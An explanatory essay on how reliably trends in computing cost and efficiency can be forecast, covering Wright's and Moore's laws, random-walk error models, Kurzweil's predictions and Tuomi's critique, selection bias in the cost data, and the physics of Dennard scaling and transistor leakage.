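For all five formulas, *a* lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and *b* between 0.024 and 0.028. If the logarithms are base ten and both values are taken from the middle of these ranges, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 3 after twenty.

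Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, by a small margin. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and Goddard's law did worse at short ones. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies, such as beer and memory chips, as between formulas.

The test also favored Wright's law by using actual production figures from after the forecast date, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Moore's law depends only on time, so it doesn't need them. The narrow win for Wright's law may well disappear when forecasters must also predict how many chips the world will make.

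### Cost as a random walk

A line fitted through the whole history of a technology can miss even its latest known cost, which is one reason why errors are already noticeable after a year. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead. They treat its natural logarithm, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y* this year = *y* last year + *μ* + noise

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, negative when cost is falling, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so one that raises cost by 20% this year also raises the forecast for every later year by 20%. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, an unusually expensive year would not change the forecast for later years.

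To forecast *h* years ahead, one adds *h* times the estimated drift to the current value. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds *K*²*h* to the variance of the error. The forecaster must also estimate the drift from a limited number *n* of past yearly changes. That estimate has variance *K*²/*n*, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which adds *K*²*h*²/*n*. The total is

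error variance = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*n*)

The second term exceeds the first when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. Epoch AI's recent series on chip sales provides about three yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast based on three changes, *h* = 10 and *h*²/*n* ≈ 33, so uncertainty about the trend contributes over three times as much to the error variance as future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on the 53 technologies that showed statistically significant improvement. They used five yearly changes at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. To account for this, the model lets part of each year's shock carry over into the next. If *θ* is the fraction carried over, the variance becomes

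*K*² / (1 + *θ*²) × [−2*θ* + (1 + 2*θ*(*n* − 1)/*n* + *θ*²) × (*h* + *h*²/*n*)]

A value of *θ* = 0.63 matched the observed errors across almost all horizons. With *θ* = 0 the formula reduces to the simpler one.

### An interval for computing hardware

The transistor series is 38 years long, so *n* = 37. Its drift is −0.50 and its volatility *K* is 0.24. For a forecast ten years beyond the end of the data, *h* + *h*²/*n* is 12.7 and the square bracket is 32.1. The variance is 0.24² × 32.1 / 1.397 = 1.32, so the standard deviation is 1.15. The logarithm of cost should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5.0, with a 95% interval of ±1.96 × 1.15 = ±2.25. The central forecast is therefore that transistors become *e*⁵ = 148 times cheaper, with an interval from *e*^2.75 to *e*^7.25, or 16 to 1,400 times.

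The same calculation for DRAM, with a drift of −0.45, a volatility of 0.38 and 37 years of data, gives much wider intervals:

| | Central forecast, 10 years | 95% interval | Central forecast, 20 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 148 times cheaper | 16 to 1,400 | 22,000 times cheaper | 630 to 770,000 |
| DRAM | 90 times cheaper | 2.5 to 3,200 | 8,100 times cheaper | 29 to 2.3 million |

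Plausible transistor costs ten years ahead differ by a factor of 90, even with nearly four decades of data on a famously regular trend. The cost halves every 2.5 years at the slow end of the range and slightly more than once a year at the fast end. Forecast intervals are also wider for computing hardware than for most technologies because it improves quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are harder to forecast because volatility rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

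Recent history suggests that these intervals are not too wide. Coyle and Hampton's main estimate is that the cost of computation on CPUs halved every 3.4 years between 2005 and 2015, which amounts to an eightfold fall in a decade. That is a smaller fall than any in the transistor interval, though well inside the DRAM interval. The comparison is rough, since the cost of a transistor and the cost of a calculation can change at different rates.

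Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show a hint of the same problem. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although fewer series were long enough to test this.

The value of *θ* is also uncertain. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it directly from each technology's history, the average was only about 0.25, but they needed 0.63 to reproduce the size of the errors. The series may be too short for accurate direct estimates, or the higher value may compensate for something the model lacks, such as trends that bend. In the model, each technology has a single drift that never changes. Some of the series contain breaks, but Farmer and Lafond argue that the measured errors already include their effect. That protects a forecaster only against breaks that are no larger or more frequent than those in the sample.

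### What later work changed

Lafond and colleagues reformulated Wright's law in the same way, so that yearly changes in cost depend on yearly changes in cumulative production. For 51 technologies, its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. If production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same formula for forecast error variance.

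Wright's law does better only if production growth fluctuates a lot, because fluctuations show how cost responds to production and so allow a more precise estimate of *w*. Cumulative production is so smooth that most series contain little of this information.

Lafond and colleagues used lower values of the carry-over parameter *θ* for practical forecasts, 0.19 for Wright's law and 0.23 for Moore's. With 0.23, the ten-year interval for transistors narrows from 16–1,400 to 21–1,070. The choice of *θ* therefore matters less than the volatility of the technology.

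Both laws become harder to use once production stops growing exponentially. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied how the use of 120 mature technologies spread. Many follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a plateau. On the plateau, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so under Wright's law the cost falls ever more slowly. It is hard to predict when growth will level off. For solar power, the team's 90% interval for electricity supplied in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range. Forecasts that use Wright's law have this kind of uncertainty in addition to the error in the cost curve itself.

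### Following functions across technologies

The cost database mostly follows products. Koh and Magee (2006), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, followed functions instead, which is closer to the question of whether trends survive a change of technology. They collected data on three functions, each carried out by a succession of devices:

| Function | Successive technologies |
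|---|---|
| Storing information | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transporting information | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
| Transforming information (computation) | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

They measured each function by technical performance and by performance per dollar. For computation, these are millions of instructions per second and that figure per inflation-adjusted dollar. Five of the six resulting series go back to the nineteenth century.

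Koh and Magee included a device in a series only if it outperformed every earlier one, so each series traces the best available performance. The method is practical because it needs data only on the best devices.

The rule also excludes any new kind of device that starts out worse than the old kind until it sets a record. Recorded performance can never fall, and a difficult transition appears only as a longer wait between records. A record series drawn from Koomey's sample, for example, would leave out inefficient early transistor computers such as IBM's 1620 and show only the better ones. This selection suits a forecaster interested in the best chips on the market, but it removes most of the evidence about how reliably new devices improve on old ones.

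### Why a constant exponential failed

Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant rate of progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) re-examined the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and found that the points did not lie along a straight line. They also found that the deviations from the line were not independent, since a series above the trend in one year tends to be above it in the next. Treating such points as independent makes a trend look more certain than it is.

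Their replacement includes the straight line as a special case. For performance *y* at time *t*,

ln *y*(*t*) = (1/*λ*) × ln[1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)] + error

The constants *α* and *β* set the starting level and pace, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes *α* + *βt*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Growth slows down if *λ* is positive and speeds up if it is negative. Errors at two dates can also be correlated in the model, and the correlation falls exponentially with the time between them.

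The meaning of *λ* is easiest to see from the doubling time at a given moment, which is

ln 2 × [1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)] / *β*

The doubling time changes by *λ* × ln 2 every year. If *λ* were −0.05, it would shrink by about 0.035 years annually, so a doubling time of seven years would halve in about a century and reach zero in about two. At zero the formula gives infinite performance, which is physically impossible, so Nagy and colleagues conclude that any trend of this shape must eventually break down. Their estimates of the date are too uncertain to use.

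In all six series, *λ* was negative and statistically significant. Doubling times shrank over the long run, and the team rejected exponential growth at a constant rate in every case.

Other shapes fitted about as well. One consists of two exponentials joined at a bend, whose date the computer chose to fit the data best. Another is Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, Nagy and colleagues scored the candidates with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter:

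score = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. The simple exponential has four parameters, the smoothly accelerating curve and the double exponential have five each, and the two-piece curve has six. The two-piece curve scored better than the smoothly accelerating curve in five of the six series, all except bandwidth, despite the larger penalty for its extra parameter. The double exponential scored worse than the smoothly accelerating curve in four of the six. But the differences in score were too small to rank the curves firmly.

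The data couldn't distinguish these shapes because they nearly coincide over the observed period. A gradual curve and a line with one bend can both fit the same few scattered points. Correlated errors make the shapes even harder to tell apart, because ten neighbouring records carry less information than ten independent ones. The curves diverge clearly only in the future. Progress will continue at the rate of the second piece if the two-piece curve is right, and will keep accelerating if either of the others is right.

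These results agree with Nordhaus's finding that progress in computing was much slower before the Second World War, but they do not link the acceleration to changes of device. The two-piece curve allows only one bend, while the computing series contains three changes of technology, and Nagy and colleagues say they do not treat the dates of the bends as technological revolutions. A direct test would compare the rates of progress just before and after each change of technology, as Koomey did for energy efficiency, and would need far more data around each change.

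The data also end too early to show the recent slowdown. Koh and Magee published in 2006, just as progress in CPUs was starting to slow by some of Coyle and Hampton's estimates. None of the shapes in the comparison speeds up and then slows down. The evidence against a constant exponential is strong for the century and a half before 2006, but gives little reason to expect acceleration since then.

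### Few handovers and missing failures

The cost database contains dozens of technologies but very few clear changes of technology. Most series follow one product, such as polystyrene or aluminium, for a decade or two. The transistor series is a borderline case, since Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern integrated circuit may perform quite differently from an earlier stand-alone transistor. The error formulas therefore mainly describe how regularly one established technology improves, not the risk that it reaches its limits before a replacement is ready.

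Koh and Magee's table contains eight handovers: three in storage, two in transport and three in computation. Measuring each function twice does not add to this number, because both series record the same handovers. In all eight, a new technology arrived that could carry on the function. Even if these were a fair and independent sample, eight successes would be weak evidence, because there would still be about a 5% chance of eight in a row if a successor failed to arrive 31% of the time.

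However, this sample is biased, because Koh and Magee chose storage, transport and computation, the functions behind modern information technology, after they had already succeeded for more than a century. Other functions have stalled. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend.

The cost database lacks failures partly because much of it comes from published studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to study and publish a curve when costs have fallen. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample bias is probably strong. A series must also be long enough to analyse. Nagy and colleagues required ten consecutive years of data for each of their 62 technologies, and the shortest series that Farmer and Lafond used covers eight years. The need for a long series excludes inventions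 that never reached the market and products that manufacturers soon gave up.

Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies because cost had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. They chose which technologies to remove using the full cost histories, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This filter tends to remove technologies whose cost fell at first and later rose, because the later rise offsets the earlier fall. Forecasts that extended an early trend would have been most wrong for those technologies.

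They checked whether the results depended on the choice of technologies by repeatedly discarding about half of the 53 at random, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. This shows that no small group within the 53 drives the result, but not how including the technologies left out of the 53 would have changed it.

The missing failures matter more for the next change of technology than for existing chips. Silicon transistors have a long record of production and falling costs, so the database is a reasonable guide to them, apart from physical limits. Candidates to replace them are still in laboratories or small-scale production, and these data include almost no past failures from those stages. A device that engineers abandoned after five years of rapid improvement would be too short-lived for either set of cost series, and Koh and Magee's records would include it only if it had already overtaken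 the technology it was meant to replace.

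## Why a trend can outlast the technology behind it

A trend's survival through past changes of technology is a reason to expect it to survive another only if whatever kept it going still operates. Engineers and economists have proposed several causes. Sceptics reply that the trends that lasted may have no common cause, and that people simply picked them out because they lasted.

### Overlapping S-curves

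A technology usually improves slowly while engineers learn to make it work, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The logistic formula describes this S-curve:

performance = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling, and *k* is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate falls to half of *k* when performance reaches half the ceiling, and to a tenth of *k* when performance reaches 90% of the ceiling.

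Buyers who always choose the best technology move from one S-curve to the next, following a path along the tops of the curves called the envelope. Suppose each technology has a ceiling 1,000 times higher than the last, and a new one arrives every 20 years. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, so the envelope doubles about every 2 years on average, even though no single technology improves at a steady rate.

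If one successor comes ten years late, the same ten doublings take 30 years, and the average doubling time rises from 2 to 3 years. Most of the delay is a plateau, and a forecaster who extended the two-year trend across it would be wrong by a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

New devices also tend to start out less efficient than the ones they replace. A device that starts at a hundredth of the old one's maximum efficiency and doubles every 1.5 years needs ten years to catch up. To avoid a gap in the trend, engineers must have the new device working at that starting level ten years before the old one stops improving.

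This model takes the ceilings and arrival dates as given, so it doesn't explain why successors have been good enough and early enough to keep the trend going. The doubling time would be 3 years instead of 2 if the next ceiling were only 100 times higher, and 1.5 years if it were 10,000 times higher.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 well-known machines, grouped into five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would give a straight line. By his estimate, computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

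His explanation is feedback. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and success attracts more money. In his simplified model, computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the stock of knowledge about building computers. This knowledge grows in proportion to the total computation in use, which is power per dollar times spending, *N*. It follows that

growth rate of *W* = constant × *N*

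With constant spending, computing power grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, which gives the upward curve.

The equations include no limit, so they can't explain how progress continues past one. Kurzweil explains this with a separate claim that when a technology stalls, more research goes into its successor. In Kurzweil's (2006) example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes as far as they could, then switched to transistors, which were already used in radios.

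The transistor and the integrated circuit both appeared well before the technologies they replaced had stopped improving. Bell Labs researchers invented the transistor in 1947, a year after ENIAC, and tube computers became hundreds of times more energy-efficient over the following decade. Engineers made the first integrated circuits in 1958 and 1959, just as good transistor computers were coming onto the market. Pressure from a stalling technology may have sped up the adoption of these successors, but it does not explain their invention. The transistor also took about twelve years to get from the laboratory to a machine like IBM's 7090.

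### The sixth technology

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would follow. His leading candidate was the carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms that researchers had already built into laboratory circuits. Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube-based circuit to reach the market the next year.

Chipmakers did start building upwards, but with silicon. They now make flash memory in many layers and place stacks of memory chips beside the processors in AI accelerators. In a chapter published by the OECD, Kressel lists three-dimensional designs among the innovations that improve electronic systems as the shrinking of transistors nears its end. These are changes in design, and molecular devices have not replaced the silicon transistor. Most of the logic in a processor still lies in a single layer. In *The Singularity is Nearer*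 (2024), Kurzweil still placed the transistor's successor in the future.

In 2001, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. In Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the latest figure on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. That is about 150 times less than he forecast, and inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

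Kurzweil's forecast was too high because he predicted that growth would accelerate. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. His forecast therefore required 23 doublings in 23 years, but his later data show about 16. In the Science Friday interview, he described an "absolutely straight line" since 1939 instead of the upward curve he had described before. Between the first and last values he gave, computing per dollar doubled every 1.55 years on average, almost exactly Nordhaus's figure for 1945 to 2006.

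### The dispute with Tuomi

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that computing had never followed a regular exponential. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. Counts could also jump for reasons unrelated to better transistors. In 1998, one Celeron processor went from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within months because Intel moved memory onto the chip.

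Tuomi also showed how easily people can make such a trend look straighter by choosing which dates to use. For example, one could date a 16-kilobit memory chip to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, when shipments peaked.

For prices, Tuomi used a study of American desktop computers that adjusted for improvements in quality. He concluded that prices had never halved every 18 months, the rate given in a popular version of Moore's law. But he made a mistake when converting yearly rates to halving times. He treated a 41% yearly fall in price as if it were 41% growth, which doubles a quantity in 24 months. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in 16 months.

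| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time, Tuomi | Halving time, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

By this measure, prices did halve faster than every 18 months in the late 1990s. Tuomi's broader point still holds, because the pace of decline more than doubled over the period. Measurement is also a problem, as another study that Tuomi cites found that prices fell only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

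Rieber quotes Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, then the quarter-MIPS computer (250,000 instructions per second) he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the 1,000-MIPS machine he had recently bought for $2,000 "never really existed". He also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear, but Rieber points out that Tuomi hadn't claimed this. Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used the word loosely.

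Two machines decades apart establish an enormous average gain, which Tuomi did not deny, but not steady progress in between, which he did.

### Targets that helped to fulfil themselves

Progress may also stay regular because companies expect it to. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software, mostly from separate companies that must invest years in advance. Each company risks having its product ready too late, or so early that nobody will buy it yet. A shared timetable reduces that risk. The industry published one as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose 2001 edition set targets up to 2016.

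The lithography specialist Chris Mack, quoted by HughPickens.com in *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, calls Moore's law a "self-fulfilling prophecy" that companies kept going for fear of falling behind their competitors. Pricing could also be self-fulfilling. According to Tuomi, Robert Noyce, who later co-founded Intel with Moore, offered chips at Fairchild for much less than they cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. The low prices brought in large orders, which helped to lower the cost.

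Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove the industry, because companies could hardly have followed a rule whose content kept changing. The 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors assumed three years. Companies were also free to abandon the rule if they saw no profit in following it. In the mid-1980s Intel had a leading one-megabit memory chip, but it would have needed about $400 million of new factories to win a significant share of the market, so it left the memory business.

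Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, is a cleaner test because the industry missed the roadmap's target. The 2002 edition projected growth until 2016, but Rieber notes that actual speeds fell far short because the exponential trend had ended by 2004. It ended because chips had become too hot. A shared target can coordinate work that engineers already know how to do, which probably made progress within silicon more regular, but it can't supply a solution they don't have.

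A roadmap is also less useful when the technology changes. Suppliers can prepare for a smaller silicon transistor because they know roughly what it will need. When several devices compete to replace silicon, each requires different materials and machines, and companies can't coordinate until they agree on one.

### More researchers for each doubling

A trend can stay steady while the effort needed to sustain it grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the number of researchers working on chips by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

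That period contains about 21 doublings, and 18^(1/21.5) is 1.14, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had stopped growing while the work needed for each doubling kept rising by 14%, the next doubling would have taken 2.3 years instead of 2, and the next five would have taken about 15 years in total instead of 10.

These results conflict with Kurzweil's equations, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources devoted to computing. If research is the relevant resource, an 18-fold increase should have made progress 18 times as fast. Instead the pace stayed roughly constant, because new ideas became harder to find about as quickly as companies added researchers.

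In a 1979 paper that Tuomi quotes, Moore calculated that the cost of designing a chip was doubling every two years, even though manufacturing cost hardly depended on the chip's complexity. He assumed that an hour of work became 10% more expensive each year, which implies that the hours needed to design a chip were growing by nearly 30% a year.

New markets paid for the extra effort. Tuomi describes how digital watches and calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC and finally the internet each brought the industry new customers when demand for its existing products was running out. In this account, the trend lasted because of growing demand, which has little to do with the switching device. Investment in AI now plays the same role. But a market can't grow faster than the economy forever, and if research budgets level off, progress should slow gradually even without a physical limit.

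### Trends chosen in hindsight

The sceptical explanation is that a long trend looks reliable because people chose both the function and the machines after seeing how they turned out. In steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), an investor extends Kurzweil's chart, showing only the best machines. The investor says that thousands of others lie unseen below the line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. One of the plotted points was a forecast for 2026 rather than a measurement.

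Picking the best machines raises the whole trend line but doesn't necessarily make it steeper. The slope increases when there are more machines to choose from in later years. If performance scatters around the trend by a factor of 3.4, as energy efficiency does in Koomey's sample, and the scatter is log-normal, the best of 1,000 machines would be about eight times as good as the best of 10. Going from 10 candidates a year to 1,000 over seventy years would therefore add three spurious doublings to a total of about 45, so chance variation among similar machines can't have produced the trend.

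Choosing the winning kind of machine matters more. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in the early 2020s as in 2005. Hampton's estimate for CPUs and GPUs together is only 100 to 300 times over a longer period. The last machine on Kurzweil's list is a Google AI accelerator, according to Letters from Prometheus, so his figure includes gains from specialising in one kind of arithmetic. Someone running ordinary office software gained much less.

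The choice of function matters most, because several measures of computing that once looked just as regular have stalled. The figures below for single-processor speed and disk density come from John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017). The memory figures come from an earlier textbook of theirs, which Rieber quotes.

| Measure | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
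|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of PC processors | 2.2 years (1981–2000) | about 28 years (2004–2024) |
| Speed of a single processor | 1.7 years (1986–2003) | 3.3 years (2003–2011), then 6 (2011–2015), then 20 (2015–2018) |
| Capacity of a DRAM memory chip | 1.5 years (about 1978–1998) | 2 years (from 1998), then 4 (2006–2010) |
| Density of data on hard disks | 1 year (late 1990s), then 2 (2004–2011) | more than 14 years (around 2017) |

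Clock speed grew regularly from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, with no sign that the growth would slow. Extending that trend to 2024 gives nearly 4,000 gigahertz. The fastest Intel desktop processor of that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, about 600 times less.

Hard disks show how an accident can hide a slowdown in a technology. The price per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Rieber blames the floods for the rise in prices and for the comparatively flat prices in the years that followed. A flood can explain a temporary shortage, but the density of data on each disk also began growing more slowly at about the same time, which suggests that the technology itself had slowed.

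When progress on some of these measures slowed, other improvements took over. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip after clock speeds stalled, and flash memory replaced disks in most personal computers. Someone describing the trend in hindsight can choose whichever measure kept growing. Rieber considers computation per dollar a reasonable choice because most buyers care about how much work they get for their money. It suits AI especially well because developers can divide the training of a neural network among thousands of processors, but programs that must run one step at a time gained little from the extra processors.

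Computation per dollar has also passed a partial test. Kurzweil had chosen this measure by 2001, so he could not have picked it because of its growth since then. On his own favourable list, growth kept its long-run average pace but did not accelerate as he had forecast. Hampton's broader data show a marked slowdown. Neither result tests whether the trend can survive a change of technology, because computers used silicon transistors throughout this period.

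### What to expect at the next handover

These explanations lead to different expectations for what happens once silicon transistors stop improving. Under the S-curve model, the outcome depends on whether a replacement is ready in time. A candidate that is still a hundred times worse than silicon in some essential respect needs about a decade of rapid progress to take over, so the current state of the candidates is a better guide to whether there will be a gap in progress in the 2030s than the smoothness of past transitions is.

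If Kurzweil is right about research pressure, a successor should arrive soon after the old technology stalls, and progress should then speed up. The years since 2004 are evidence against this. Clock speeds have been nearly flat for two decades, which is longer than it took to get from the first transistor to transistor computers, and the industry has responded mainly with new silicon designs.

Shared targets should keep progress regular while companies agree on what to build, but they should help less during a change of device, when companies don't agree. The growth in research effort suggests that progress will slow gradually unless budgets keep rising. A new device might make improvements easier to find again, but Bloom and his colleagues measured only one device, so their work offers no evidence either way. Money from AI makes a serious attempt at a new device more likely, but it doesn't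 ensure that any particular device will work.

If hindsight explains most of the apparent continuity, there is no general reason to expect a new technology to arrive in time to continue a trend. Some measure of computing will probably keep improving, but it may not be the one a forecaster extended. The measures that stalled make the hindsight explanation hard to dismiss, but it can't fully account for the continuity, because choosing measures in hindsight did not produce a trillionfold gain.

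The best-supported reasons that past trends continued are growing research budgets and the freedom to change designs. Both can improve efficiency without a new device, so it is reasonable to expect further progress after the present methods of shrinking transistors run out. But that progress may not keep the old doubling time, and a new device may not be ready when silicon levels off.

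## Why smaller transistors saved energy, and why the gains slowed

Until about 2000, chips became more efficient largely because manufacturers kept shrinking the same device, the transistor. They continued to shrink it after that, but each step saved much less energy. The way a transistor uses power explains both the early gains and the slowdown.

### How a switch uses energy

A transistor is an electrical switch. When the voltage on an electrode called the gate rises above the threshold voltage, current flows through a short strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel, so together they form a capacitor, which stores charge. To turn the switch on, a circuit has to charge this capacitor and the wire that leads to it.

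Charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes a charge of *CV*. The power supply delivers that charge at voltage *V*, so it spends an energy of *CV*². Half of this becomes heat during charging, and the other half becomes heat when the circuit discharges the capacitor again. One full cycle therefore costs

energy per switch ≈ *CV*²

Halving the capacitance halves this energy, but halving the voltage cuts it by three quarters.

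Almost all chips today use CMOS circuits, which have transistors in complementary pairs. When one of the pair conducts, the other blocks, so current flows only briefly, while the circuit changes state. In older nMOS circuits, current flowed the whole time a circuit held one of its two states. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues write in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. CMOS dates from 1963, but the industry adopted it for large chips only in the 1980s, when nMOS chips had begun to draw more than 10 watts.

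The second source of power consumption is leakage. A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through, which wastes power whether or not the chip is computing.

### Dennard scaling

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described how to shrink a transistor by a factor *k*. Engineers divide every length, including the insulator's thickness, and every voltage by *k*. They multiply the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, by *k*. Voltage per unit length then stays the same throughout the device, so electrons move at the same speed and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

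The other effects follow step by step:

| Quantity | Reason | Changes by a factor of | For *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | Gate area ÷ insulator thickness | (1/*k*²) ÷ (1/*k*) = 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Current | Same current per unit of width, smaller width | 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Delay | Charge ÷ current, or *CV*/*I* | (1/*k*²) ÷ (1/*k*) = 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | *CV*² | 1/*k* × 1/*k*² = 1/*k*³ | 0.36 |
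| Power per transistor | Energy ÷ delay | 1/*k*² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | Both sides shrink | *k*² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | Power per transistor × density | 1 | 1 |

A *k* of 1.4, the industry's usual step between generations, doubles the number of transistors in a given area. Each switch then uses about 2.7 times less energy and works 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gets no hotter. With a new generation every two years, energy efficiency would double every 1.4 years.

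Dennard and his colleagues tested the recipe by building transistors at two sizes, with *k* = 5. The channel shrank from 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. After they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided. Electrons moved about 10% less freely in the smaller devices because of the heavier doping.

Manufacturers followed Dennard scaling only loosely. According to Horowitz and colleagues, manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, because CMOS had already saved so much power. After that, voltage fell in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre generation. Power per unit of area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled clock speeds with each generation even though transistor speeds rose by less. Strict Dennard scaling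 of the supply voltage therefore lasted only about a decade. Koomey's efficiency doubling time of 1.53 years for the microprocessor era is close to the theoretical 1.4 years, but some of that progress came from the move to CMOS and from better design.

### The voltage that would not shrink

The 1974 paper also identified the property that later ended the trend. Some current still flows below the threshold voltage because electrons in the silicon have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier meant to block them. This current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. Cooling the chip by a factor of *k* would restore the scaling but upset the current, so Dennard and his colleagues concluded that designers would have to accept this behaviour at room temperature.

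Leakage did little harm while thresholds were high. The conventional transistor in the 1974 paper had a threshold of about 2 volts. But each 100-millivolt reduction in threshold voltage multiplies leakage by ten on a hot chip, according to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006). At that rate, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts makes a transistor leak 100 times as much.

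*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power grew from 0.01% of switching power when features measured 1 micrometre to about 10% at 100 nanometres. It also calculates that 80 billion transistors, the number on an H100, would draw 520 watts if each leaked 10 nanoamps at 0.65 volts. Leakage would then use most of such a chip's power budget even when the chip was idle. Lowering the threshold voltage by another 100 millivolts would multiply the leakage power by ten.

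Lowering the supply voltage alone makes a chip slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold too restores the speed but increases leakage, so designers have to balance leakage against switching power. Horowitz and colleagues report that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, so much of the leakage in fast chips of that time was deliberate. The 2006 paper found that fast chips had reached this balance at the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance.

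The insulator reached a limit at about the same time. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), it leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers replaced it with materials such as hafnium oxide, which give the gate the same control through a thicker layer. This fixed the insulator's leakage but not the threshold problem.

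If the voltage stays constant while everything else shrinks, energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k*. Speed still rises by a factor of *k* and density by *k*², so power per unit of area rises by *k*², or about twofold per generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected a fourfold increase over two generations. Chips were already hard to cool, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds.

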